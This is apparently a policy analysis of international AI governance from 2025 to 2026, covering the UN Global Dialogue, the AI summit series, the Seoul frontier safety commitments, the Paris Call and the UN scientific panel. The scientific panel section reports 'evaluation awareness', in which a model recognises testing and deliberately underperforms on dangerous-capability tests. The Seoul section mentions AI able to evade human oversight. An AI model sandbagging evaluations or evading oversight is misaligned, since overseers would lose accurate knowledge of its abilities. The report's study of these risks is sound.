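The co-chairs' summary, as CADE reports it, counts more than 3,000 participants, while EJIL: Talk! gives more than 4,200. In the closing session, Tammsaar used the larger number for "registered participants" from nearly 170 member states. The summary and the United Nations' official website, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, both say that 163 countries sent delegations.

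The most likely explanation is that some people registered but did not attend, so the summary's figures are the better measure of attendance. The Global Network Initiative gives a third figure of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, which it attributes to remarks the co-chairs made just after the meeting. That figure was probably an early or partial count, and the co-chairs had two months to correct it before they published the summary.

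At least 30 UN members therefore sent no delegation, and visa problems kept some individuals away. The head of the Lawyers Hub, an African law and technology organisation, reported for the human rights group and named two people who had been unable to attend because they were refused visas. She also estimated that the average African participant spent €2,500.

### Capacity first or safety first

In the consultations, governments put capacity-building first and most other groups put safety first. This split is hard to interpret because the form asked each respondent to choose at most four of the seven themes as priorities for urgent action, as the OECD (2026) response shows.

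If the organisers ranked the themes by how many respondents chose them, the top theme may not be the one respondents cared about most. Suppose 100 governments reply. Sixty care most about safety and 40 about human rights, but all 100 also tick capacity-building. Capacity-building then comes first, although no government considers it most important.

The word "safety" also covers different concerns. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, chose safety but not human rights, yet it proposed putting human rights and transparency under the heading "AI Safety". The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) wanted the Dialogue to move beyond a "narrow focus" on AI safety and address harms that people already experience, especially in poorer countries. A company worried about cyberattacks and a charity worried about deepfakes could both choose safety. The ranking is therefore poor evidence that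 these groups agree on what to do about frontier AI.

The split did not exclude anyone's priority in Geneva, because the co-chairs could give both subjects a session and record each group's views. It will matter more in 2027, when governments alone must agree on priorities. The groups that put safety first may comment but will not decide, so safety will probably reach the text only as part of a bargain over computing power and training.

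The priorities of building capacity and improving safety overlap, since training an official in Nairobi to test AI models does both. But Indonesia's minister ended her statement with the principle "capacity before compliance". If countries accept duties only after receiving help, and nobody has promised the money, the duties may never begin. A possible compromise is to start with duties on governments that already have frontier developers and the staff to oversee them, and give other countries more time.

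### National statements on rights and access

The speeches on the second afternoon show where governments' positions overlap.

| Speaker | Human rights | Access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Its approach is "grounded on" human rights | Wants "widely accessible" AI; is expanding computing power for European scientists and start-ups |
| Indonesia | Must remain "at the heart of AI governance" | Wants computing resources, AI in local languages and voluntary financing |
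| India | One of its basic principles | Wants to close capacity gaps first |
| Pakistan | No mention | Wants open-source models, shared computing power and progress on a global fund |
| United States | No mention, but a reference to liberty | Wants to spread American AI across partner countries |
| Russia | No mention | Objects to restrictions by suppliers of models, cloud services and chips |

EJIL: Talk! examined the written statements and found that the statement from the Group of 77 and China did not refer to human rights, dignity or freedom. Statements by Türkiye, Japan and a group of countries that promotes AI capacity-building did not mention human rights either, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay mentioned them explicitly. EJIL: Talk! concludes that a rights-based approach divides countries.

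The division is real but less clear-cut than the joint statement suggests. Indonesia and India, both members of the Group of 77, raised human rights when they spoke for themselves. A large bloc may leave out a subject because its members disagree or have other priorities, so the omission does not mean that every member is opposed. All of these governments had also accepted a resolution that lists human rights among the Dialogue's themes. Agreeing on what a developer or a police force must do would be much harder than agreeing to mention human rights.

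EJIL: Talk! describes universal access to AI as the theme most likely to produce commitments. Almost every speaker wanted wider access, which is a good start for a negotiation, but they wanted it on different terms. Pakistan wanted public funding and technology that others could not withdraw. The US speaker hoped that exporting the "full AI stack", meaning everything from chips to applications, would become "an occasion for bilateral diplomacy". A government that can negotiate access country by country has little reason to give up that leverage in a universal agreement.

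The United States sent only working-level representatives to Geneva. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the White House science office, spoke on the second afternoon. Kratsios, the office's director, spoke when the Security Council discussed frontier AI in September. He warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

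Governments also disagreed about whether rules should be binding. Strickland called voluntary cooperation between government and industry "the only AI security approach agile enough" to meet new challenges without stifling innovation. Austria's state secretary said voluntary guidelines were not enough and called for a binding framework. More money for training would not settle that dispute. Governments could still agree on a voluntary text with precise duties, which would give Austria less than it wants but might be acceptable to the United States.

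### Four areas of convergence

The programme note for one session, published by the United Nations, said discussions would help identify "possible priority actions" for the co-chairs' summary. The co-chairs instead reported four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network reproduces. The table lists what each area leaves unsettled.

| Area of convergence | What a government would still need to know |
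|---|---|
| AI can support development if countries weigh its benefits against its risks and build capacity as well as access | Who assesses the risks of a particular system, and who can stop its use |
| Large gaps between countries make investment, cooperation and shared technology "essential" | Who pays, how much, and which countries receive help first |
| Human rights, and especially the protection of children, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle" | Whether developers or governments have this duty, and what they must do after considering rights |
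| Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform" | Which initiatives should become compatible, and who chooses when two of them conflict |

Child protection is perhaps the closest to a decision. The Center on International Cooperation notes that it stood out among the recurring themes, and Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge at the opening. Countries with very different political systems can support it. A specific version might require every company that offers a chatbot to children to publish the results of safety tests by January 2028. Governments would still have to settle the age limit, the tests and the penalty, and might agree on much less once they tried.

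The four areas of convergence roughly match the four sessions, except on safety. The third session covered safe, secure and trustworthy AI as well as compatibility between national rules, but the corresponding area mentions "interoperable approaches" and not safety, testing or incident reporting. Although most groups outside government had ranked safety first, the co-chairs did not make it a separate area of agreement. CADE's list of the summary's recurring themes does not include frontier safety either. The most likely reason is that everyone could accept compatible rules without first deciding how strict the rules should be.

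These findings omit the firmest requests from civil society groups. Five coalitions had asked the co-chairs to adopt a "precautionary approach" as the baseline for developing AI and to list uses that might warrant a ban, according to Global Network Initiative. The third area reflects their general concern for human rights but contains neither request. One would expect this if the co-chairs included only points that no large group of governments rejected.

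Some reports made the outcome sound more decisive than it was. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that the Dialogue itself had "called for" a global governance system. Guterres and several delegations did call for one, but the meeting had no procedure for adopting a joint call. In their summary, the co-chairs acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

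### Specific proposals from the safety session

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, proposed "minimal viable interoperability", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Before the 2027 session, countries would work on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and ways to test models in several languages. Each country could keep its own laws. The proposal does not specify who would draft the common documents or which governments would have to use them.

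Two other speakers showed how difficult the work might be. An adviser to the Japanese government said that officials had compared the G7's Hiroshima framework with the framework for advanced models used in South-East Asia and found some gaps but many more similarities. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, was less optimistic. His company had tried to use AI to match sets of rules and found that the same word could refer to different requirements. In one international standard, "transparency" meant that a company had to be able to explain its model, while under the EU's AI Act it meant keeping logs and other evidence. A shared vocabulary would therefore not be enough, and experts would have to compare the rules requirement by requirement.

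Bogantes Zamora led the session with Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI. In September the two published an article, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), that went further than the four areas of convergence. They called for independent tests of new systems against agreed thresholds before release, publication of developers' safety procedures, and a trust fund to help poorer participants attend. They wrote in their own names, so the article does not show that the governments in the room agreed.

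Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) considers Costa Rica's plan achievable by 2027 because the measures are technical and not overtly political. It accepts that the Dialogue cannot bind the United States or China and expects the most progress among other countries. That seems right for terms and documents, but incident reporting is more political because a government may have to reveal that one of its companies caused harm abroad. If only countries without frontier developers used a common form, it would help them compare the incidents they observe, but they would learn much less about what went wrong inside the developers' laboratories.

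### What changes in New York

The second session will take place on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because they must lead the governments' consultations on "common understandings" as well as run the meeting and write a summary.

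The resolution sets no voting rule for these consultations and no procedure for a deadlock. The co-chairs will probably seek consensus, as governments did when they created the Dialogue. The understandings need only concern "priority areas" for AI governance, so the co-chairs may be tempted to settle for a list of subjects. Tammsaar set a higher standard in his closing speech by passing on a challenge to return in 2027 with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments".

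The common understandings will feed into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, but sources disagree about the date of the review. The resolution assigns it to the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, and a November 2026 article from the Center on International Cooperation also dates it to that month. Tanner and colleagues place it in May 2027, alongside the New York session, but May cannot be right because the eighty-second session will not have opened by then. Since the resolution does not require governments to agree by May, a September review would give them about four months after the New York session to finish the text.

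The General Assembly may also use the review to decide whether the Dialogue continues, since the current mandate covers no session after New York. The co-chairs need a result that justifies renewing the mandate, but a demanding text could turn some governments whose support they need against it. Chatham House notes that a new Secretary-General could not abolish the Dialogue alone but could give it less priority.

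### Results that would count for or against the universal approach

Strong support would come from a text that requires named parties to do something new by a fixed date. For example, every government might agree to name a contact for serious AI incidents by March 2028, and those with frontier developers might agree to pass on reports within two days. The result would be more impressive if the Group of 77 backed it together with the United States or China, because these governments have wanted different things. Observers would then have to check in March 2028 whether the contacts existed and answered.

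An agreement on computing power or training, with named donors and amounts, would show that a universal forum can produce practical cooperation. It would be weaker evidence of cooperation on safety unless some of the money paid for testing or incident response. If forty governments adopted Costa Rica's list by themselves during the New York meeting, the UN would have proved useful for forming a coalition. That would be a stronger argument for dividing the work between forums than for requiring every country to agree.

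A text that only repeated the four areas of convergence would be stronger evidence against the universal approach than the Geneva summary is. Governments will have had a mandate to agree, specific proposals to choose from and more than a year since the first session, so they could no longer blame a vague result on the meeting's lack of power.

The reason for a failure would still matter, because it would determine whether a vote could help. If most governments supported a precise text and one or two blocked it, the problem would be the consensus requirement, and supporters could take the same text to a vote in the General Assembly. If governments could not agree even on which subjects deserved a precise text, voting would not solve the problem. The co-chairs could help outsiders tell these cases apart by publishing each draft and recording which governments objected to which paragraph.

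## Whether the AI summits agreed on less as they widened

The UN Dialogue was open to all 193 member states from its first session, while the AI summits started small and grew. The first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, brought together 28 countries and the European Union on one subject, the dangers of frontier AI. The fourth, in New Delhi in 2026, produced a declaration on seven subjects that 89 countries endorsed. The later declarations contain much less about frontier safety, but this alone does not show that adding countries caused the change.

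### Four summits compared

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 countries, the EU, companies | Governments and companies, mostly online | People from over 100 countries | Heads of state, officials, company executives |
| Government signatories | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | Leaders' text: 10 countries and the EU; ministers' text: 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU, the African Union Commission | 89 countries, the EU, a UN agricultural fund |
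| Notable refusals | None | China attended but did not sign | United States, United Kingdom | None among the main AI powers |
| Subjects | Mainly frontier AI risks | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Six priorities, including access, jobs and the environment | Seven pillars, including skills, science and growth |
| Actor and action on frontier safety | Developers should test; governments should share evidence | Governments should work with companies on safeguards | None | None |
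| Date for that action | None | The next summit, for proposals on risk thresholds | None | None |
| Follow-up | Meet again in 2024 | Summit in France | Other AI events, but no next summit | No meeting named |

At Bletchley, governments agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, does not contain the words "frontier", "safety" or "risk", and uses "voluntary" ten times.

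The Paris text falls between them. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, signatories praise the first two summits for their work on safety and "note" the commitments companies made there, but make none of their own on frontier models. Knott points out in *Paris AI Summit summary* that the text also omits the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley. The organisers also gave safety little prominence. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that participating organisations had to present company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and that the safety report was discussed in a back room.

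The Paris summit did produce results on subjects other than frontier safety. A group of founding members launched a platform for public-interest AI, and the signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. The summit will therefore look less successful to a critic who measures only frontier safety than to a government interested in energy or jobs.

The decline also started from a modest agreement. The Bletchley text gives developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety testing, but it requires no specific test and gives no date except the year of the next meeting. A smaller group made a firmer promise in a separate statement on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies in this group, but not China. Even this promise was slow to take effect. Four developers had agreed to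 let governments test models before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had yet to provide access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### What became of the Seoul commitments

Companies made the clearest promise of the summit series. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit, 16 of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Four more companies, 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia, joined before the Paris summit.

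Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework had to explain how the company would assess severe risks, at what threshold a risk would become intolerable, and what it would do as a model approached that threshold. The UK government announced at the time that the companies had also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough.

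The commitments settled who had to act, what they had to publish and when. But each company would set its own threshold, so it could keep its promise by publishing one that no model was likely to reach. The commitments also did not assign an outside body to check compliance.

By the Paris summit, roughly a dozen of the 20 companies had published a framework. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, while xAI had published only a draft. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in the first ten days of February 2025, which suggests the deadline made a difference. Velasco and colleagues had argued just before Paris that regular summits were essential for turning early discussions into firm commitments.

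Governments did worse with a similar deadline. In Seoul, ministers recognised that AI able to "evade human oversight" could pose severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). They planned to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit, but the Paris text contains no thresholds.

In 2026 it is easier to check whether a company has a framework than whether it follows one. Since 1 January, a California law has required the largest frontier developers to publish a framework, so one published this year is weak evidence that the Seoul promise still has an effect of its own. The promise may, however, have helped make such laws possible. Velasco and colleagues say the summit commitments provided a basis for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

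The promise to stop is much harder to assess. Companies can revise their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI added to its own that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To judge compliance, an outsider would need each company's test results, the threshold in force at the time and the reasons for its decision to release. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text assigns anyone to collect this information.

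The summits' requests to companies also changed. In New Delhi, companies made commitments about evidence on AI use and jobs, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). The research could be useful, but the commitments don't oblige anyone to withhold a dangerous model.

### Possible reasons for the change in focus

**More participants.** If every signatory must accept a text, a larger group may agree on less. The two Bletchley texts fit this explanation, since all 28 countries endorsed a general declaration while ten of them agreed on testing. But those ten may have been the countries most interested in testing, and they would probably have agreed on it however many others attended.

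Of the 28 countries that warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley in 2023, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi declaration. These 26 may have accepted a weak text because newcomers would not sign a stronger one. But they could also have issued a separate statement on frontier safety, as the smaller group had done at Bletchley. If they no longer wanted one, the newcomers cannot fully explain why the summits agreed on less.

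The two best-known refusals to sign in Paris came from earlier participants rather than newcomers. They were the United Kingdom, which had started the series, and the United States, where most frontier development takes place. The Paris text had twice as many government signatories as the Bletchley text but covered a much smaller share of AI development.

Negotiators have limited time, so each subject added to a summit leaves less time for the others. A government can also get credit for progress on skills or energy without confronting a disagreement about safety. Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues warned that the summits' focus might drift. They said France's tracks on work, innovation and culture could bring in many more technology companies and draw the summits into wider disputes, such as those over social media.

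The AI summits took on more subjects as they gained participants, partly because governments without frontier developers had more reason to attend once the agenda included access and development. A summit can also have many participants and a narrow agenda. A hundred governments could meet only to discuss incident alerts, for example.

The host chooses much of the agenda, and the summits' names reflect this. Britain held a "Safety Summit", France an "Action Summit" and India an "Impact Summit". The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that India "widened the lens" to AI's effects on development. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes India's summit as the first in the series held in the Global South.

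Britain hosted the first summit and co-hosted the second, in Seoul. Velasco and colleagues thought that the early hosts' expertise in AI safety had helped, and that future hosts might have less of it. This fits the timing well, since the change came at the first summit Britain did not help to run.

**American and British policy.** A new US administration took office on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that Vice President JD Vance told delegates that excessive regulation could hold the industry back. Britain gave almost the opposite reason for rejecting the agreement, objecting that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with national security.

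A year later, both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although it has even less practical detail on governance than the Paris text. The American signature is easier to explain, because New Delhi's signatories promise to respect national sovereignty and recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", which is close to Washington's position. Concessions to secure that signature may therefore explain the text's weakness as much as the preferences of dozens of new participants do.

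A summit host seeking investors has a reason to promote AI and say less in public about its dangers. RUSI reports that President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI at the Paris summit, and that the EU followed with a €200 billion investment fund. The headline figure in New Delhi was $200 billion.

An announcement at a summit does not show that investors influenced the declaration. Companies also attended Bletchley and Seoul, where they made their most demanding safety promises. To show commercial influence, a researcher would need successive drafts showing that safety language was removed after a company or an economics ministry objected.

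### Too many changes at once

These explanations are hard to separate because most of the changes came together.

| Step | Signatories | Subjects | Hosts | US position | Frontier safety in governments' texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley to Seoul | About the same for ministers, fewer for leaders | Somewhat more | Britain stays, with South Korea | Little change | More specific |
| Seoul to Paris | About twice as many | Many more | France takes over | New administration, which refuses to sign | Almost disappears |
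| Paris to New Delhi | About half as many again | Still many | India takes over | Same administration, which signs | Disappears |

The largest loss of agreement came between Seoul and Paris. Within nine months, the number of signatories, the subjects, the hosts and American policy all changed, and investment announcements became prominent in Paris. Because these changes coincided, the timing alone can't show which of them caused the loss.

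Four summits would be too few to separate the effects of five causes even if the changes had come one at a time. The causes may also have affected one another. For example, a host that wanted investment might have added commercial subjects, which attracted more countries and so made a safety text harder to agree on. In that case it would make little sense to single out one cause.

The order of the summits could matter as well. Governments that have already recognised a danger gain little by recognising it again, so later summits had to try to agree on harder things, such as common thresholds. Agreement might have declined somewhat even if the same 28 countries had met each year under the same host.

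A comparison is more informative when at least one of these factors stays the same. France allows such a comparison because it hosted the wide summit of February 2025 and, under the same president, a much narrower meeting in November 2026.

### The Paris Call as a counterexample

Macron's second meeting restored frontier safety as the main subject. Signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also promise to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. None of this appeared in the French text of 2025. France hosted both meetings, so having a French host did not prevent a text on frontier safety.

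The Paris Call suggests, however, that small membership is not enough to produce clear decisions. Six countries and ten companies signed it on the first day, but Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared risk limits. It also has no deadlines. Developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in line with their existing arrangements, so a company could argue that it already complies.

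The Seoul commitments covered more companies and still had a deadline. Only five of the 16 original Seoul signatories had signed the Paris Call by 10 November: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The later pledge therefore had fewer of the Seoul companies but was no clearer about when signatories must act. Whether drafters insist on a deadline seems to depend on more than the number of parties.

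One possible reason is that the Paris Call was open to further signatures. On the day of the meeting, the Prime Minister of Canada described the statement as still "being updated". A small group that wants more governments to join may leave out anything that might deter them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, and the organisers may have hoped that Washington would sign later.

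The wording also changed slightly. The Canadian version calls for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Government.nl version add "verification" to that list. Verification, which would let outsiders check whether developers kept their promises, is a significant goal. But adding the word changes little for now, because the Canadian version already provided for oversight by national authorities and independent third-party evaluation, and the addition does not specify who the evaluators are or when they must start.

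The Paris Call is a counterexample to the simple claim that fewer participants produce clearer decisions, but it is consistent with the more modest claim that a small group can more easily keep to one subject. It came 21 months after the Paris summit, by which time AI was far more capable and a group of national leaders had just called for control of frontier models. These developments might have put safety back on the agenda at a larger meeting too.

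The G7 summit in Évian that June was another small meeting with company executives present, and its leaders left even their own reporting framework for AI developers out of their texts. The Paris Call's signatories still credit the Évian AI meeting with helping to prepare for the call. France hosted both, and the contacts it made in June may have made agreement easier in November.

By 10 November, the G7 members Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom had signed the Paris Call, while Germany, Italy and the United States had not. Long-standing allies with similar economies can disagree even about a text without deadlines, so limiting the next summit to such countries would not guarantee agreement.

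### What Geneva could show in 2027

The next summit, in Geneva in June 2027, has the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". According to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026), its two priorities are AI as a source of innovation, well-being and social progress, and the reliable and responsible development and use of AI. The Swiss government expects to spend almost six million francs and says that sponsors must have no influence.

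La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, has also said that governance must be "operational" and that everyone, including developing countries, should be able to take part in AI. These plans keep the wide range of subjects covered in Paris and New Delhi, and probably the wide participation too. They allow for a commitment on frontier safety but do not guarantee one.

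The Geneva summit would be strong evidence against the view that broader summits agree on less if it combined a broad agenda with a precise safety commitment. For example, 80 governments, including the United States and China, could agree that from January 2028 every developer of frontier models must give a named institute access to them before release. The summit would then have as wide a membership as New Delhi's and a clearer safety commitment than Bletchley's.

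If a summit produced a vague declaration from all participants and a testing agreement with set dates among fifteen governments, it would repeat the pattern of Bletchley. That outcome would fit the view that small groups can agree on more, but it would be stronger evidence if the fifteen had first offered their text to the whole summit. Drafts recording each government's objections would then show whether new participants, the United States or the host had weakened the text.

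The Swiss could also separate the effect of more participants from that of more subjects. They could invite every government to a session on one question, such as who must be alerted to a serious AI incident, and ask for a decision by the end of the summit. If a hundred governments agreed, that would suggest that the long agendas in Paris and New Delhi were a larger problem than the number of participants. If they failed, the number of participants would be a more plausible cause, unless one powerful government had blocked the decision.

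Britain wants to bring international AI standards to the G20 group of major economies in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). That would put a demanding text before a group that includes the United States, China and India but is much smaller than the New Delhi summit. If the G20 agreed on standards that the Geneva summit had just rejected, the difference in membership would be a likely reason, because both meetings would take place in the same year and under the same US administration.

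The Geneva summit could also revisit the Seoul commitments, three years after the companies made them. The hosts could ask each of the 20 signatories which framework it now follows, whether any of its models has crossed a threshold and, if so, what it did. They could publish the answers before the summit, with a blank space for any company that did not reply. This would not require a new treaty or the consent of every government, and it would record which companies could show they had kept their commitments.

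## How scientific reports reach negotiators

Negotiators who want a common rule for testing AI need to know what the tests can detect, but most are not computer scientists. The simplest way to inform them is for scientists to write them a report. Governments have commissioned two major reports, one through the AI summits and one through the UN. Both describe serious dangers, but it is hard to find an agreement whose wording either report changed.

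### The UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in the same resolution as the Global Dialogue. An open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of the applicants, with no more than two of any nationality, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

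Governments had created the panel without a vote, but they approved its members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China, Russia and European countries voted in favour. If the Assembly had required consensus, the United States could have blocked the list, which included two Americans.

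The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. The members review existing research rather than run their own experiments. They first met on 3 March, and Ressa told reporters that they wrote their preliminary report in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript. The preliminary report came out on 1 July, and the first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

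The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers health, education, jobs and human rights as well as safety, but not military AI. Its main finding on safety is that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. One reason is that a model may recognise when someone is testing it, which is called "evaluation awareness". The model could then deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, so a reassuring result may be wrong.

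The panel can also issue thematic briefs between its annual reports. It planned briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work, and in November it published one on testing AI in local languages. Oweke notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. This is a drawback, but a brief can reach negotiators while they are still drafting.

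### The International AI Safety Report

The summits' report dates back to Bletchley, and Bengio chairs it too. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. The report is narrower than the UN panel's because it covers only the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI.

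Officials read the report. At the New Delhi summit, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and Adam Beaumont, director of the AI Security Institute, joined a session on it, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). But neither the New Delhi declaration nor the Paris declaration mentions the report.

There is some evidence that scientific reports influence what officials discuss. Participants at the July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe thought that the UN panel's report and an earlier report had helped different forums focus on similar risks, including lost jobs and biological threats. They also credited the UN report with broadening the UN's attention from capacity-building to include safety. However, the UN panel cites the earlier report for several central claims, and Bengio helped lead both, so their agreement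 is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

### Why the panel does not recommend policies

At the launch of the UN report, an Al Jazeera journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine AI models before release. The question was topical because the US government had just lifted an order that had forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. Bengio replied that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence.

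If the panel had recommended compulsory testing, the United States, which prefers voluntary cooperation, could have dismissed the report as campaigning and ignored its evidence along with its advice. Governments would also have had more reason to fight over who sits on the panel, since its members would be choosing policies. Ressa said that avoiding prescriptions made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) offers some support for this in China, as it presented the findings as a scientific consensus. Washington is harder to win over, as its vote against the panel's members showed.

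A panel that makes no recommendations leaves the hardest step, deciding what to do about its findings, to people with less technical knowledge. A diplomat who reads that safety tests are unreliable still has to work out whether to ask for better tests, more access for outsiders, a delay before release or something else. Companies can do this, as can governments with their own AI experts. A small foreign ministry probably cannot, although the panel is supposed to put all governments on a more equal footing.

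Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act. Bengio told reporters that policymakers therefore need decisions that hold up whether AI progress stalls or continues at its present pace. Advising them on such decisions still requires someone to compare policies, which the panel is reluctant to do.

The UN gives this job to the Dialogue. Ressa said that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", and Guterres told the meeting that the Dialogue "must now give the world direction", according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. But the scientists had left the decision to the Geneva meeting, which had no power to prescribe anything.

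In practice, the panel does make some mild policy recommendations. Its report calls structured dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical", and a UN platform for it "one promising option".

Bengio's own distinction between truth and preferences suggests that the panel could go further. It could say whether a testing rule would catch more of the dangerous models, which is a factual question even if the answer is uncertain. It could do so without taking a position on whether the extra safety is worth a three-month delay, which depends on what people value.

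### How governments approve climate reports

Governments help choose the questions for Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists remain responsible for assessing the evidence and writing the reports.

| | UN AI panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' role | Appoint the members | Nominate an advisory panel | Help set questions, review drafts and approve the summary |
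| Who controls the findings | The 40 members | The experts | Scientists control the reports; governments must approve the summary's wording |
| Frequency | Yearly, with briefs in between | Editions in 2025 and 2026 | Every six to seven years |

If a summary of a scientific report on AI went through the IPCC's procedure, the draft might say that safeguards "lag behind" AI's capabilities. A government with large AI companies might ask for "may in some cases lag behind", while another might want to keep the original. The scientists would explain which version the evidence supports, and the governments would argue until they agreed on the wording.

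A government that has approved the sentence can hardly claim in later negotiations that safeguards are adequate, so negotiators can move on to discussing what to do about them. Its officials will also have read the summary closely, which they might not do if the report were just emailed to them.

When governments have to approve a scientific report, they may fight over policy by arguing about the science. Oweke reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Bengio said that people who had seen this "political wrangling" advised the AI panel to keep science and policy apart. The resulting text may also be weaker than the evidence justifies. Approval also does not guarantee action, as the slow progress on climate change shows.

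For AI, the larger problem is delay. The UN panel cites research in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued through a six-year IPCC cycle, the length would double 10 to 18 times before the next report. Even with yearly reports, it would double two or three times between them. Governments could limit their approval to a short summary each year, but a dispute over one paragraph might still delay the summary until after the Dialogue.

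Governments disagreed about their own influence over the UN panel when they designed it. According to Oweke, the bloc of developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The richer countries largely prevailed.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise. Experts would draft the annual report, and a separate advisory council could review and add to it without approving each line. This might preserve much of the benefit with fewer drawbacks. If governments sat on the council, any that disputed a finding would have to object openly, and other countries could compare the objection with the evidence. But a government that stayed silent would be less committed to the findings than one that had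 approved them.

### Doubts about the panel's independence

Without governments' approval, the UN panel's authority depends largely on trust in its independence. A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not yet earned that trust. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so they are not opponents of the idea.

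Their first concern is money and personal interests. The report lists its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not how much each gave or on what conditions. It also contains no declarations of the members' interests, although Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of improper influence. They want published declarations, a committee that can exclude members from discussions where they have a conflict, and pooled funding that no single donor controls.

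They also criticise the panel's evidence. The panel warns against relying on developers to test their own models, yet many of its claims about capabilities come from developers or organisations close to them. It may have had little choice, because outsiders mostly see the data companies decide to share. It could still state who produced each important result, so that negotiators could tell a company's claim from an independent test.

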